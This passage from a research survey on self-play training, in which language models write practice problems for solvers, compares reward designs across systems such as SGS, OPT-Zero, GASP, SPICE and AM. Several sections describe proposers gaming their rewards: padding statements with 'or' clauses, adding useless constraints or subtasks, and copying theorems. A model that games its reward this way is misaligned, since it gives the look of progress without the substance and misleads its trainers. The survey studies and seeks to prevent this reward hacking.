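Bailey and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a language model can judge whether a smaller problem would help with a larger one. Their results support a narrower claim, because they wrote the Guide's rubric during a long test run in which they repeatedly read the generated problems for flaws and instructed the Guide to score flawed problems lower. The finished rubric mentions disjunctions ("or" statements) at three of its five levels of complexity, so the Guide didn't have to identify them as a problem on its own.

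The main measure of its success was also the share of conclusions containing "or", which the rubric penalizes directly. A fairer test would set the rubric first and then let the conjecturer find a new kind of clutter. For instance, the conjecturer might replace a short expression with an equivalent but confusing one, leaving the conclusion a single statement.

The Guide doesn't learn during the run. Bailey and colleagues think a fixed Guide is probably not enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of conjecture that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour conjectures whose target problems were solved soon afterwards.

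There is some evidence that the conjectures may prepare the solver for its targets. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the share of rounds with a usable conjecture rose as the solution approached. But if a target is about triangles, for example, a solver that was improving at triangle problems for any other reason would also start to solve more conjectures about triangles before it solved the target.

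### Freezing the conjecturer

A conjecturer that never trains can't learn to exploit its reward. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, uses a fixed language model to write practice problems. In SGS, a frozen conjecturer was better than none, but the solver soon learned most of what it could from the conjectures. The number of suitable conjectures then fell, and training became much like ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

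The frozen conjecturer also did worse than the version without the Guide, so training on solve rates alone helped in this experiment, even though the trained conjecturer eventually produced mostly cluttered statements. Unlike the untrained proposer in Absolute Zero, the frozen conjecturer in SGS did not share a network with the solver, so it could not change at all.

The solver's training method also matters, because a conjecturer can learn only if the solver's attempts differ. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. The solver's entropy (how varied its output is) quickly collapsed. The solver then solved a problem in either nearly every attempt or none, so few conjectures earned a reward and the conjecturer learned almost nothing. With this solver, full SGS had essentially the same fitted ceiling as CISPO without a conjecturer.

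Bailey and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their usual rule of training only on accepted proofs of harder problems. The solver's output stayed varied, and they suggest that the supply of new conjectures helped. They also suggest that CISPO might work as well if a bonus for variety were added.

### Do solve-rate rewards have to produce clutter?

Bailey and colleagues say that a conjecturer rewarded only for solve rates learns to exploit that reward in long runs. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

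1. The proposer's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds.
2. Clutter can produce any solve rate that earns a reward.
3. It is easier to reach a rewarded solve rate reliably with clutter than with a new idea.
4. Training makes the proposer favour whatever earns rewards most reliably.
5. The proposer can add clutter at least as fast as the solver learns to deal with it.

If all five hold for long enough, most of the problems will end up cluttered.

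Few systems base their reward on the solve rate alone. STP uses filters, and R-Zero penalizes repetition and large changes to the challenger. Even the version of SGS without a Guide penalized very long outputs and showed the conjecturer a target. These additions may slow or redirect the drift, though they don't refute the argument. For instance, the targets in SGS kept the conjecturer useful for a time but didn't keep its statements clean.

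The eight-clause example shows how clutter can produce a chosen solve rate. A solver that guesses at random succeeds half the time with two clauses and a quarter of the time with four. However, a prover that learned to write one command to try every clause in turn would not need to guess, and could solve any of these statements whose provable clause was easy.

The argument depends most on cluttered problems being easier to produce than deep ones. Both earn the same reward if their solve rates match, so something else has to favour clutter. For "or" statements, the reason is that adding a clause to a provable statement always gives another provable statement, while a conjecturer that tries to include a new idea may write something false and earn nothing.

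Joining uncertain statements with "or" also makes the result more likely to be provable, because proving any one of them proves the whole. If each of eight clauses independently has a 30% chance of being provable, the chance that at least one is provable is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. This may explain why the conjecturer without a Guide produced so many more solvable statements, and why its clutter took the form of "or" clauses. Adding clauses with "and" would have had the opposite effect, since all of them would have to be provable.

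Pretraining makes clutter rare at first, but it can become common if training keeps rewarding it. Suppose 1% of conjectures are cluttered and each round multiplies the odds of clutter by 1.05. The share would be only 1.3% after five rounds, but about 50% after 94 rounds and 99% after 195. These numbers are invented, but they show how clutter could eventually dominate even if its growth is too small to notice in a short experiment.

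The solver could still learn to recognize the provable clause, and the cluttered problems would then become easy and earn no reward. In SGS without a Guide, the conclusions grew longer as well as more cluttered, as expected if the conjecturer had to keep adding material to keep the problems hard. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

The argument therefore implies that clutter is likely under some conditions but not inevitable. The strongest evidence for the argument is a single experiment with one 7B model in Lean. In that experiment, the cluttered version of self-play still solved more targets than ordinary training did, which counts against the conclusion that clutter makes self-play useless.

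### Rewarding structure instead

If rewarding solve rates leads to cluttered problems, a system can instead reward a problem's structure directly. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, did this for optimization problems, which ask for the best value of some quantity within given limits. In their system, OPT-Zero, the proposer writes a story with matching formulas and code. The solver sees only the story and has to work out the formulas and code. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, computes the correct answer from the proposer's formulas.

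A problem that Gurobi can't solve earns nothing. For the rest, the reward depends on whether the proposer's own code gives the right answer and on a structural score with five parts:

- the number of variables in use (25%)
- the number of distinct constraints, or limits (25%)
- the average number of variables in a constraint (20%)
- the share of variables that appear in more than one constraint (15%)
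- the share of constraints connected to one another through common variables (15%)

This score penalizes some obvious forms of clutter. An exact copy of a constraint adds nothing to the count and brings a small deduction. If a story joins two unrelated problems of equal size, only half of the constraints are connected, so the score falls by 0.075. Problems that are too large also lose credit. The ideal numbers of variables and constraints come from recent problems that the solver answered between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and a problem with three times the ideal number gets 67% of the credit for that part of the score.

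After 15 rounds, the solver averaged 81.6% across six sets of test problems. With a simpler proposer reward, which gave 1 for a correct problem and 0 for anything else, it averaged 76.7%, only slightly better than the 75.1% it reached with no proposer training. About a third of the 4.9-point gap between the two rewards comes from a test set with 42 problems, on which the two versions of the solver differed by four correct answers. The gap is 3.4 points if every test problem counts equally.

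This comparison doesn't test the argument about solve rates, because the simpler reward ignored them. Jiang and colleagues report that the structural reward also did better than one based on solve rates. They avoided solve rates partly because the solver would have to make many more attempts to calculate them during the proposer's training. The system still uses solve rates to decide which problems the solver trains on and to set the ideal size.

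Jiang and colleagues say that later problems became richer without becoming arbitrarily complicated. Their published examples make this less clear, because two of them include limits that cannot affect the answer. In one from the tenth round, a city planner choosing from eight resources for an event can pick at most two of resources 1 and 2, and at most two of resources 7 and 8, but each group has only two members. In an earlier example, a logistics company has 100 units of delivery capacity, but it can run at most 20 routes, each using at most four units, so it never needs more than 80.

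Under the score the paper describes, useless limits like these would count as distinct constraints and help connect the variables. The reward detects a copied constraint by its identical text, but it doesn't check whether a constraint changes the answer. The proposer's instructions may also have encouraged useless limits, since they suggest adding variables and constraints to make a problem harder.

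Whether a detail is clutter depends partly on what the solver is supposed to learn. Extra constraints may do less harm in OPT-Zero's problems than in a theorem, because its solver is learning to turn descriptions into formulas, and real descriptions often contain constraints that turn out not to matter.

### Paying for longer tasks

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives its proposer a direct incentive to make tasks longer. Its agents act in simulated households, science laboratories and collections of phone and web apps. The proposer explores one of these worlds, carries out a task and then describes it. It can declare subtasks along the way, and the system saves the state of the world after each one. In one household, for example, a proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, declared that a subtask and put the plate back. The task became "Cool a plate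 and put it in a cabinet."

The solver gets full credit if it reaches the same final state and partial credit for reaching the saved states on the way. The proposer's reward for a valid task is

1 − |2s − 1| + 0.3 × (number of subtasks) + 0.3 × (number of different kinds of action)

The part of the reward that depends on the solve rate is at most 1, but four subtasks add 1.2. A proposer could therefore get a higher reward by dividing an easy task into many pieces than by finding a task of ideal difficulty. Because the reward counts subtasks separately, growth in their number is weak evidence about the effect of solve rates.

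The average number of subtasks in the app world grew modestly, from about 0.8 to 2.3. A separate analysis in the paper gives a smaller increase, from 0.89 to 1.19. To check whether the proposer was padding its tasks, Liu, Belli and colleagues worked backwards from the final result to find which steps had contributed to it. With the reward for subtasks, a larger share of steps contributed, while the total number of steps was about the same.

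Later steps also came to depend more on earlier ones. The average number of links, where one step uses information from a previous one, rose from 0.57 to 1.13. This is a better sign of real difficulty than length alone, because a solver can't treat linked steps as separate small tasks. Some tasks were still padded. In one late example, the proposer listed logging in to a music service as a subtask, although its instructions excluded this and a filter was supposed to remove unsuitable tasks.

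On the app tests, the larger of two solvers completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 45.8% for a version without subtasks. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by people reached 62.7%. In the version without subtasks, the solver received no partial credit and the proposer had no reason to build tasks in stages, so the gain can't be attributed to better tasks alone. The gain was largest on complicated tasks, where partial credit should matter most because a solver often fails every attempt.

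The proposer trained for only 60 steps in the app world, so padding might still increase in a longer run. But it also had less opportunity to pad than a conjecturer in Lean, which can add another "or" clause without having to prove it. The proposer had to carry out every step of its own task within 40 turns, and repeated subtasks earned no reward.

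## Usefulness for a given target

Filters and rubrics can keep a proposer from writing clutter, but a short, clean problem may still contribute nothing to the problems that people want solved. A problem is useful for a target if training on it makes the solver more likely to solve that target. This is learning progress, as defined earlier, with the target T as the only reference problem:

U(x, T) = P_T(θ′) − P_T(θ)

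A problem's usefulness depends on both the target and the solver, so a problem that is useful for one target or solver may be useless for another.

### Similar, easier and useful

One possible target is the theorem that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. The statement "√4 is rational" looks almost the same and is far easier to prove, but practising it teaches a solver nothing it needs for √2, because the whole proof is that √4 = 2.

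The usual proof that √2 is irrational twice uses the statement "if n² is even, then n is even", which mentions neither roots nor fractions. If √2 = a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 2b², so a² is even and therefore a is even. Writing a = 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is also even, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms. A measure of resemblance to the target would rank a statement about √4 above this one, and a proposer told only to write something easier might make the same choice.

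Usefulness can also be hard to observe. Suppose a proof needs two ideas and the solver finds each with a probability of 1%, so it finds both in one attempt out of 10,000. Practice on a good lemma raises the first probability to 50%, which makes the solver 50 times more likely to prove the target. But its chance of success is still only 0.5% per attempt, so the chance that all 128 attempts in a test would fail is slightly more than half.

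### Measuring the effect on the solver

The most direct approach is to train the solver and see whether it improves. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, take this approach in SOAR, the system mentioned earlier. A teacher writes problems for a student and receives a reward when the student improves on a set of hard problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* takes these from the hardest parts of mathematics benchmarks, where the student had failed in all 128 attempts. The reward for a group of new problems is

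R = (accuracy on the hard problems after training on the group) − (accuracy before)

This is close to the definition of usefulness, with a group of problems in place of x and a set of targets in place of T. Scoring a group can capture the value of two lemmas that help only when the solver learns both, but the scores are noisy. *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, described earlier, tested the student on 92 hard problems at a time. If a group of new problems doubled the student's chance of solving each hard problem from 0.5% to 1%, one attempt at each would still produce no correct answers 40% of the time. The reimplementation averaged four training runs per group to reduce the noise. It ended with lower scores than the untrained model in both coding and mathematics, but the experiment was run only once and departed from the original method in five ways, so it is weak evidence against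 SOAR.

*CompassPlay* replaces the trial training with a calculation. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the solver's parameters, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Let g(x) be the gradient for a verified solution to a new problem, and g_ref the gradient for the solutions to some reference problems. A small training step of size η on x lowers the reference loss by about η times the inner product g(x) · g_ref. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

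r = g(x) · g_ref / (|g(x)| × |g_ref|)

Suppose the solver had only two parameters and g_ref were (3, 4). The table compares three possible problems.

| Gradient of the new problem | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The second problem, whose gradient is large but points partly in another direction, scores higher on the inner product, while the first scores higher on the cosine. Using the cosine stops a proposer from raising its reward through large gradients alone, but it also discards information about how much a problem would help. When *CompassPlay* compared the two scores in one run each, the cosine finished 2.3 points ahead in coding and 3.0 in mathematics, although the inner product had led in mathematics until about step 160.

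The choice of reference matters as much as the formula. In the main coding experiment, the solver practised on Absolute Zero's Python puzzles, but the reference was 32 mathematics problems with written solutions. The proposer never saw them. A puzzle could earn the reward only if the solver answered it correctly in some but not all attempts. The table gives average accuracy late in training, with the standard deviation where there were three runs.

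| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Cosine with the 32 problems | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

Assuming the runs are independent, the gain over the difficulty reward is about 3.5 standard errors in coding but only 1.5 in mathematics. The improvement is therefore clearer in coding, although the reference problems were mathematical. The gradients take time to compute. After 69 GPU-hours for each method, the cosine's lead was 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

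In Lean, *CompassPlay* used no outside solutions. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and the gradient of the old theorem's proof served as the reference. The proposer learned to copy the theorem it saw. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near copies. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5% were identical to the original apart from names and spacing.

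These copies fit the definition of usefulness, because practising a theorem makes a solver better at proving it. They are worthless only because the solver could already prove the theorem. An unsolved target would give some protection, since the solver would also fail on an exact copy and the proposer would get no reward.

*CompassPlay* reduced copying by multiplying the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the share of symbols that the two statements have in common. A conjecture with an overlap of 0.9 therefore keeps a tenth of its reward. Near copies then fell below 0.5%, and after 150 iterations the solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems assembled by Bailey and colleagues, compared with 2,010 when only difficulty was rewarded. The paper emphasizes that its method reached 2,010 with 40% less computation. Both comparisons are accurate, but progress was by then so slow that a difference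 of 21 theorems corresponded to 57 iterations, and each method ran only once.

### Starting from problems the solver cannot solve

An approach that takes less computation is to show the proposer a hard target and ask for a related problem. SGS does this with unsolved theorems and uses its Guide to judge relevance. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) does it for programming without a judge. Its targets, called goalposts, are 146 problems chosen from a set of 601 contest problems because the solver did not solve them before training, during several runs of reinforcement learning, or after training with Absolute Zero.

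The proposer receives a goalpost and writes an easier version, called a lemma, which the solver must get right in three to seven of ten attempts. The proposer then receives only the lemma and writes a harder version, called a lift, which the solver must get right in one to five of ten attempts. Hiding the goalpost at this stage is meant to make the proposer build on what the solver can do instead of copying features of the goalpost. The rewards depend on solve rates, peaking at 50% for lemmas and 10% for lifts, and don't measure whether either problem helps with the goalpost.

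In one published example, the goalpost is to find the largest number of cells that a man in iron armour can reach from any starting cell on a grid containing magnets. He can't move again once he is next to a magnet. The lemma is to find the largest connected group of open cells in a maze, which is good practice in exploring a grid. But in the goalpost, a cell beside a magnet is a dead end that several regions can share, so the usual method of marking each cell as visited once gives wrong counts. The lift adds diagonal moves and "additional complex patterns of walls", which make it harder than the lemma but no closer to the difficulty in the goalpost.

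Jana and colleagues acknowledge that their proposer often copies the story of a problem instead of its idea, and makes problems harder by adding constraints. They suggest using a judge to address this, since models may be better at recognizing good intermediate problems than at writing them.

On 216 newer contest problems, the solver trained with GASP had a 33.7% chance of solving a problem at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for reinforcement learning on all 601 human problems. GASP's lead over Absolute Zero amounts to five or six problems. Jana and colleagues used the same 216 problems to choose the best checkpoint from each of their own runs, but tested only a single published model for Absolute Zero.

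The result for the goalposts themselves is more striking but harder to interpret. Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 at some point in training. The baselines solved none, because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem that those methods could solve. GASP also made more attempts at each goalpost. It was tested about 24 times in each run with 100 attempts per test, or roughly 7,200 attempts in total, compared with about 3,000 in the three main runs used for the selection. The earlier models may eventually have solved some of the 11. GASP solved most of them at one checkpoint and missed them again at another, which fits a very small chance of success on each attempt.

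A one-stage version of GASP aimed at a solve rate of 30% also solved 11 goalposts, while a one-stage version aimed at 10% solved two. Problems of medium difficulty therefore seem to account for most of the progress on the goalposts. The evidence that the second stage helps comes mainly from the newer contest problems.

AlphaProof is an extreme case of conditioning on a target, because it prepares for one problem at a time. A fixed language model writes many variants of an olympiad problem, and the prover trains on them while it keeps trying the original. The variants only need to help with that problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and it published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. The olympiad score alone doesn't show how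 much the variants contributed, because it also depends on AlphaProof's earlier training and on AlphaGeometry 2.

### Problems from texts and examples

People can also influence what a system practises without naming a target, by choosing the documents its problems come from. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 20,000 documents of mathematical and general text. The model acts as proposer, writing a question whose answer is in part of a document, and as solver, answering without seeing the document. The proposer therefore has information that the solver may not have. The reference answer comes from the document rather than from a vote among the solver's answers, although the proposer can still misread the document.

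The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight attempts succeed. Some questions are multiple choice with four options, so the lucky guesses discussed earlier matter in practice. Under the paper's formula, a question the solver can only guess at would earn the proposer about 0.68 on average, out of a maximum of 1.

Two published questions, both based on the same passage about the solar system, show how the proposer changed. At step 50, it asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. At step 480, it described an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star and asked for the distance to the star. The solver can calculate this by setting the moon's ratio of diameter to distance equal to the star's. But the alien moon and star are the same sizes as our Moon and Sun, and the correct option is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a solver could also recognize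 the number.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9. R-Zero reached 39.5, Absolute Zero 40.7, and a version whose questions came from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model 43.0. A separate comparison of SPICE with and without documents gave 43.9 and 40.7. The choice of documents also influenced what the solver learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall |
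|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 | 43.2 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* uses human-written questions instead of documents. Its system, R-Few, adds a pool of example questions to R-Zero. The pool contains either 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a collection of 232,000 questions, and the challenger gets up to five of them each time it writes a question. With the larger pool, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole collection. The 4B model gained less and averaged 50.7, compared with 54.3 for the model trained on the whole collection.

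These gains don't show that the examples led to better questions, because R-Few also trains its solver directly on the human examples, with extra weight. The questions themselves are better evidence. R-Zero's questions became less varied and then much longer, while R-Few's stayed steady in length and variety. When the human examples came from one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, and examples from mathematics helped in many subjects. The paper also describes a reward for staying close to the human examples, but its printed formula has no such term.

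### Who chooses the problems?

All these systems take something from people beyond the pretrained model, but they use it in different ways.

| System | What people supply | Does the proposer see it? | Does the reward measure progress on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Hard problems with answers | No | Yes, by training and testing |
| CompassPlay, coding | 32 problems with solutions | No | Yes, by an estimate |
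| CompassPlay, Lean | 3,323 theorems without proofs | Yes, once solved | Only on the theorem shown |
| GASP | 146 unsolved problems | Yes, for lemmas | No |
| AlphaProof's variants | One unsolved problem | Yes | No, the writer is fixed |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | Yes, one at a time | No |
| R-Few | 2,300 or 11,600 questions | Yes, up to five at a time | No |

On one reading, these systems no longer choose their own problems in any important sense, because people have decided what is worth solving and the proposer only prepares the solver for it. This reading fits AlphaProof well, since its language model produces variants by rewriting a problem it is given. It also applies to SPICE, in which people name no target but the documents determine each question's subject.

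The other reading is that finding the intermediate problems is the harder part. Asking whether √2 is a fraction is easy, but it takes some insight to see that the answer depends on even squares. Mathematicians often spend years on a question somebody else asked, and are credited for the lemmas they invent along the way. A system that found such lemmas would be doing much of the same work, even if people had chosen the theorem.

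Which reading fits depends on how different the proposer's problems have to be from what it was given. The second reading would be convincing if a proposer wrote problems that looked nothing like the target and the solver then succeeded because of them. GASP's published lemmas stay close to their goalposts, and Jana and colleagues don't trace any solved goalpost back to the problems that prepared the solver for it. *CompassPlay*'s coding experiment comes closer, because its proposer wrote Python puzzles and was rewarded for their effect on mathematics problems it never saw. But the gain in mathematics was uncertain, and the paper doesn't show which puzzles produced it. So far, the evidence for the second reading shows only that guided practice helps on average, which could happen without the proposer discovering any particular lemma.

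### Solved, impossible and badly chosen targets

Once the solver has mastered a target, no problem can be very useful for it. SOAR's reward reflects this, because accuracy that is already near 100% can't rise much further. *CompassPlay*'s cosine, however, ignores the length of the reference problems' gradient, which shrinks as the solver masters them. The proposer can therefore keep earning high rewards for bringing the solver closer to solutions it already knows. GASP's goalposts are also fixed. Jana and colleagues say that the set should change as the model improves, but leave this to future work. Mastery is still a long way off, since GASP solved only 11 of the 146, and not reliably.

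If a target theorem is false, no training can produce a proof of it, so a reward for measured progress gives the proposer no incentive to work on it. But a proposer that only sees the theorem in its prompt will keep writing related problems and can keep earning rewards for their difficulty. This is a practical concern for large collections such as LeanWorkbook, where Dong and Ma's check suggested that many of the unproved statements are false.

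A target can also be too narrow. SPICE's solver did best in mathematics when training used only mathematical documents, but it scored 5.2 points lower in general reasoning than when training used both mathematical and other documents. A small reference set could likewise teach a model the style of one benchmark. *CompassPlay* took its 32 problems from the training half of a collection and used the test half as one of its five mathematics tests. The solver gained 2.6 points on that test, almost the same as its average gain over all five, so there is no sign that it mainly learned the collection's style.

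Even with a well-chosen target, a proposer can miss useful problems whose connection to the target is still unknown. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving part of the modularity conjecture, which relates two kinds of mathematical object that do not appear in Fermat's statement. Mathematicians had proposed that conjecture in the 1950s for other reasons, and nobody linked it to Fermat's theorem until the 1980s. Before then, a proposer rewarded only for progress on Fermat's theorem would have had no reason to propose the conjecture.

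## Interest without a given target

The mathematicians who proposed the modularity conjecture did not have Fermat's Last Theorem in mind, so they must have found it interesting for other reasons. A system with no target theorem needs some substitute for that judgement, and researchers have been trying to specify one since the 1970s.

### A program with 250 rules of thumb

AM (Lenat, 1976) is a program that began with 115 simple concepts, most of them about sets, and about 250 heuristics. It had no concept of number and could not prove anything. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing it, with reasons for doing each one. It repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons.

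One heuristic is that if ten times as many things fail a condition as satisfy it, a weaker condition may be more interesting. AM searched for pairs of equal sets, found very few, and weakened equality to "has the same length as", an early form of the idea of number. Another heuristic picks out the inputs that give a function its extreme outputs, when those outputs can be ranked. Once AM had a function that lists a number's divisors, it could rank numbers by how many divisors they have. Apart from 1, the numbers with the fewest are the primes. AM also looked at the other extreme, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which begin 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60.

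AM used other rules to judge what it had made. A combination of two operations counted as more interesting if it took members of a set back into the same set, or if it turned out to equal an operation AM already had. Every concept also had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which the heuristics adjusted. When Lenat gave all the concepts the same starting worth, AM did noticeably worse but did not fail completely.

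AM went on to conjecture that every number has only one factorization into primes. Lenat wrote in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that it rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" and theorems in one hour. He was more modest in *Evaluating AM* (1978). By his count, a mathematician might have considered some 130 of the program's roughly 200 new concepts, and only about two dozen of those were significant. The other sixty or seventy were "real losers". One of them tests whether x equals y and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into the set z.

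Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, although he later learned that Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. The other was that any angle up to 180° is within 1° of a sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees, if 0 and 1 count as primes. This follows from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, because every angle is within 1° of an even number of degrees. The result needs only the cases of the conjecture up to 180, which can be checked by hand.

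### How much did Lenat supply?

The heuristic about extreme outputs does not mention primes, but a person who already knew about primes might be more likely to write it. *Evaluating AM* acknowledges this danger and counts an idea as new only if neither the author nor the user knew it beforehand. By that standard, the primes are weak evidence of AM's ability to find interesting concepts, and the numbers with record numbers of divisors are better evidence. The chapter also compares the heuristics to "compiled hindsight". Bailey and colleagues' rubric for their Guide has a similar weakness, since they wrote it after reading the problems it was meant to judge.

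Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program to illustrate a wider problem in artificial intelligence research, which is that some impressive programs have unclear theoretical content. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure". This matters for the question of interest because readers need to know exactly what the rules did to judge how much of a discovery the rules already contained.

AM made all the discoveries described in *Evaluating AM* in unguided runs, and guidance from a user made it only two or three times faster. Lenat supplied the starting concepts, the rules and, less obviously, the programming language. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing that code. For instance, a small edit that makes both inputs of multiplication the same turns x × y into x × x, which is squaring. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributes AM's high rate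 of useful concepts to this close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. When he applied the same kinds of edit to heuristics, they almost always produced useless rules.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), still describe the heuristics as AM's source of power, but say that the program was ultimately limited because it could not find new ones for the fields it opened up. This fits AM's later behaviour, since it never reached infinite sets and stayed with elementary facts about finite ones, even when a user told it that sets were more interesting than numbers. Haase, in *Discovery Systems*, notes that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM showed that fixed rules can find interesting concepts close to the ones they start from, but Lenat had chosen rules and a language that suited that area of mathematics.

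### Measures that dull statements satisfy

*On the Notion of Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) surveyed five discovery programs, including AM and Colton's own HR, and found several recurring measures of interestingness, such as novelty, surprise, applicability and complexity. Each measure is reasonable, but some dull statements also satisfy it.

| Measure | What satisfies it | A dull example |
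|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Nobody has stated it before | 4,871 + 9,366 = 14,237 |
| Surprise | It connects concepts with very different definitions | n is an even prime exactly when n³ − 6n² + 12n = 8 |
| Applicability | It holds in many known cases | n = n |
| Simplicity | It takes few steps to construct | 0 = 0 |
| Complexity | It takes many steps to construct | MINIMO's theorem with four extra identities |

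The example for surprise is an apparent link between prime numbers and a cubic equation. Both sides are just complicated ways of stating that n is 2, because n³ − 6n² + 12n − 8 equals (n − 2)³.

HR's applicability score is the share of known cases that satisfy a concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, the condition n = n scores 1, being prime scores 0.25 and being perfect (equal to the sum of one's smaller divisors, like 6 and 28) scores 0.02. A program guided by this score alone would rank n = n highest, even though that condition doesn't distinguish any number from the others.

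Measures of proofs have the same difficulty. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that a routine calculation can give a short statement a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. A restatement of known facts may shorten many later proofs and so be very valuable, even though it is not novel.

### Learning a measure from a textbook

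Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure of interest instead of choosing one. In their environment, Fermat, an agent makes new concepts from old ones with a fixed set of rules similar to HR's. For example, one rule turns the relation x × z = y into "there is a z such that x × z = y", which means that x divides y. Another rule can then count the divisors of y, and fixing that count at two gives the primes. An automatic prover tries to prove or refute the agent's conjectures.

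The interestingness measure is a short Python program that scores each new concept or statement in the context of the theory so far. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes variations on the best programs so far, and the search favours programs that lead the agent to more items on a fixed list. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. Another list has 67 items about one finite field, a number system with 27 elements. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested an existing search method, FunSearch, and their own EvoAbstract, which also extracts useful subroutines from good programs for later programs to use. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run.

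| Measure | From zero and "next number" | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR: fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR: five measures, equal weights | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Combining HR's five measures with equal weights worked less well than preferring concepts that took few steps to construct. One reason may be that the printed formula for novelty gives a concept a higher score, rather than a lower one, when more of the other concepts have the same examples.

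The learned measures did much better, especially from basic arithmetic. The reusable subroutines added little. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch by 1.6 items from basic arithmetic, with a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs, and FunSearch did better in the other two settings. The best average is only 13% of the textbook list. The search also used the same list to select measures and to score them, so the results don't show whether a measure learned in one subject would work in another.

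Even the best measures gave too much weight to equality, which many other concepts use, and the agent filled its theory with redundant statements. When it did reach the primes, the theory was so large that the agent rarely did anything valuable with them.

### Theorems that compress

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, propose a measure of a whole body of theorems. They hypothesize that a desirable body of theorems summarizes everything provable. It should have a short description, yet many provable statements should be only a few steps of reasoning away from it. Chen and Li's theorem graph also counts the theorems within a few steps of what a prover knows, but it doesn't penalize a long list of known theorems.

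The following example, whose numbers are not Bengio and Malkin's, shows how such a measure could separate a general theorem from an isolated fact. Suppose the statements of interest are the values of 1,000 sums, from 1 + 2 up to 1 + 2 + … + 1,001. Computing each sum separately takes 500,500 additions in total. The formula n(n + 1)/2 takes three operations per sum, so if proving it takes 20 steps, the total falls to 3,020, a saving of more than 99%. Storing the fact that the numbers from 1 to 50 add up to 1,275 saves only about 9%, even though 952 of the sums can start from it.

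The answer depends on which statements the theorems have to summarize. If all provable statements count equally, dull ones dominate. Joining propositions with "and", as in Barkeshli and colleagues' earlier example, produces so many dull statements that a shortcut for long chains of "and" might compress more proofs than any theorem about primes. Giving more weight to the statements that mathematicians study would fix this, but the measure would then rely on human choices. Any real system would also have to estimate the distances, because finding the shortest proof of each statement is far too much work.

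Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether human mathematics can be picked out from the structure of all provable statements without considering what the statements mean. They do not assume that it can, and they compare mathematics to the history of life, in which natural selection was a powerful constraint but chance events also affected what evolved. Their structure contains only provable statements, and nothing in it marks a statement as an open conjecture. To describe how mathematics develops, they add a series of graphs of the theorems, conjectures and concepts under discussion at each time.

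Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for an autonomous discoverer include selecting a few results as discoveries and justifying the choice, for example by calculating how much each theorem compresses other proofs. This calculation could serve as an intrinsic reward, since it comes from the system's own theory rather than an outside goal. But they also ask for independent evidence that the discoveries were well chosen, including human evaluation.

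### What mathematicians single out

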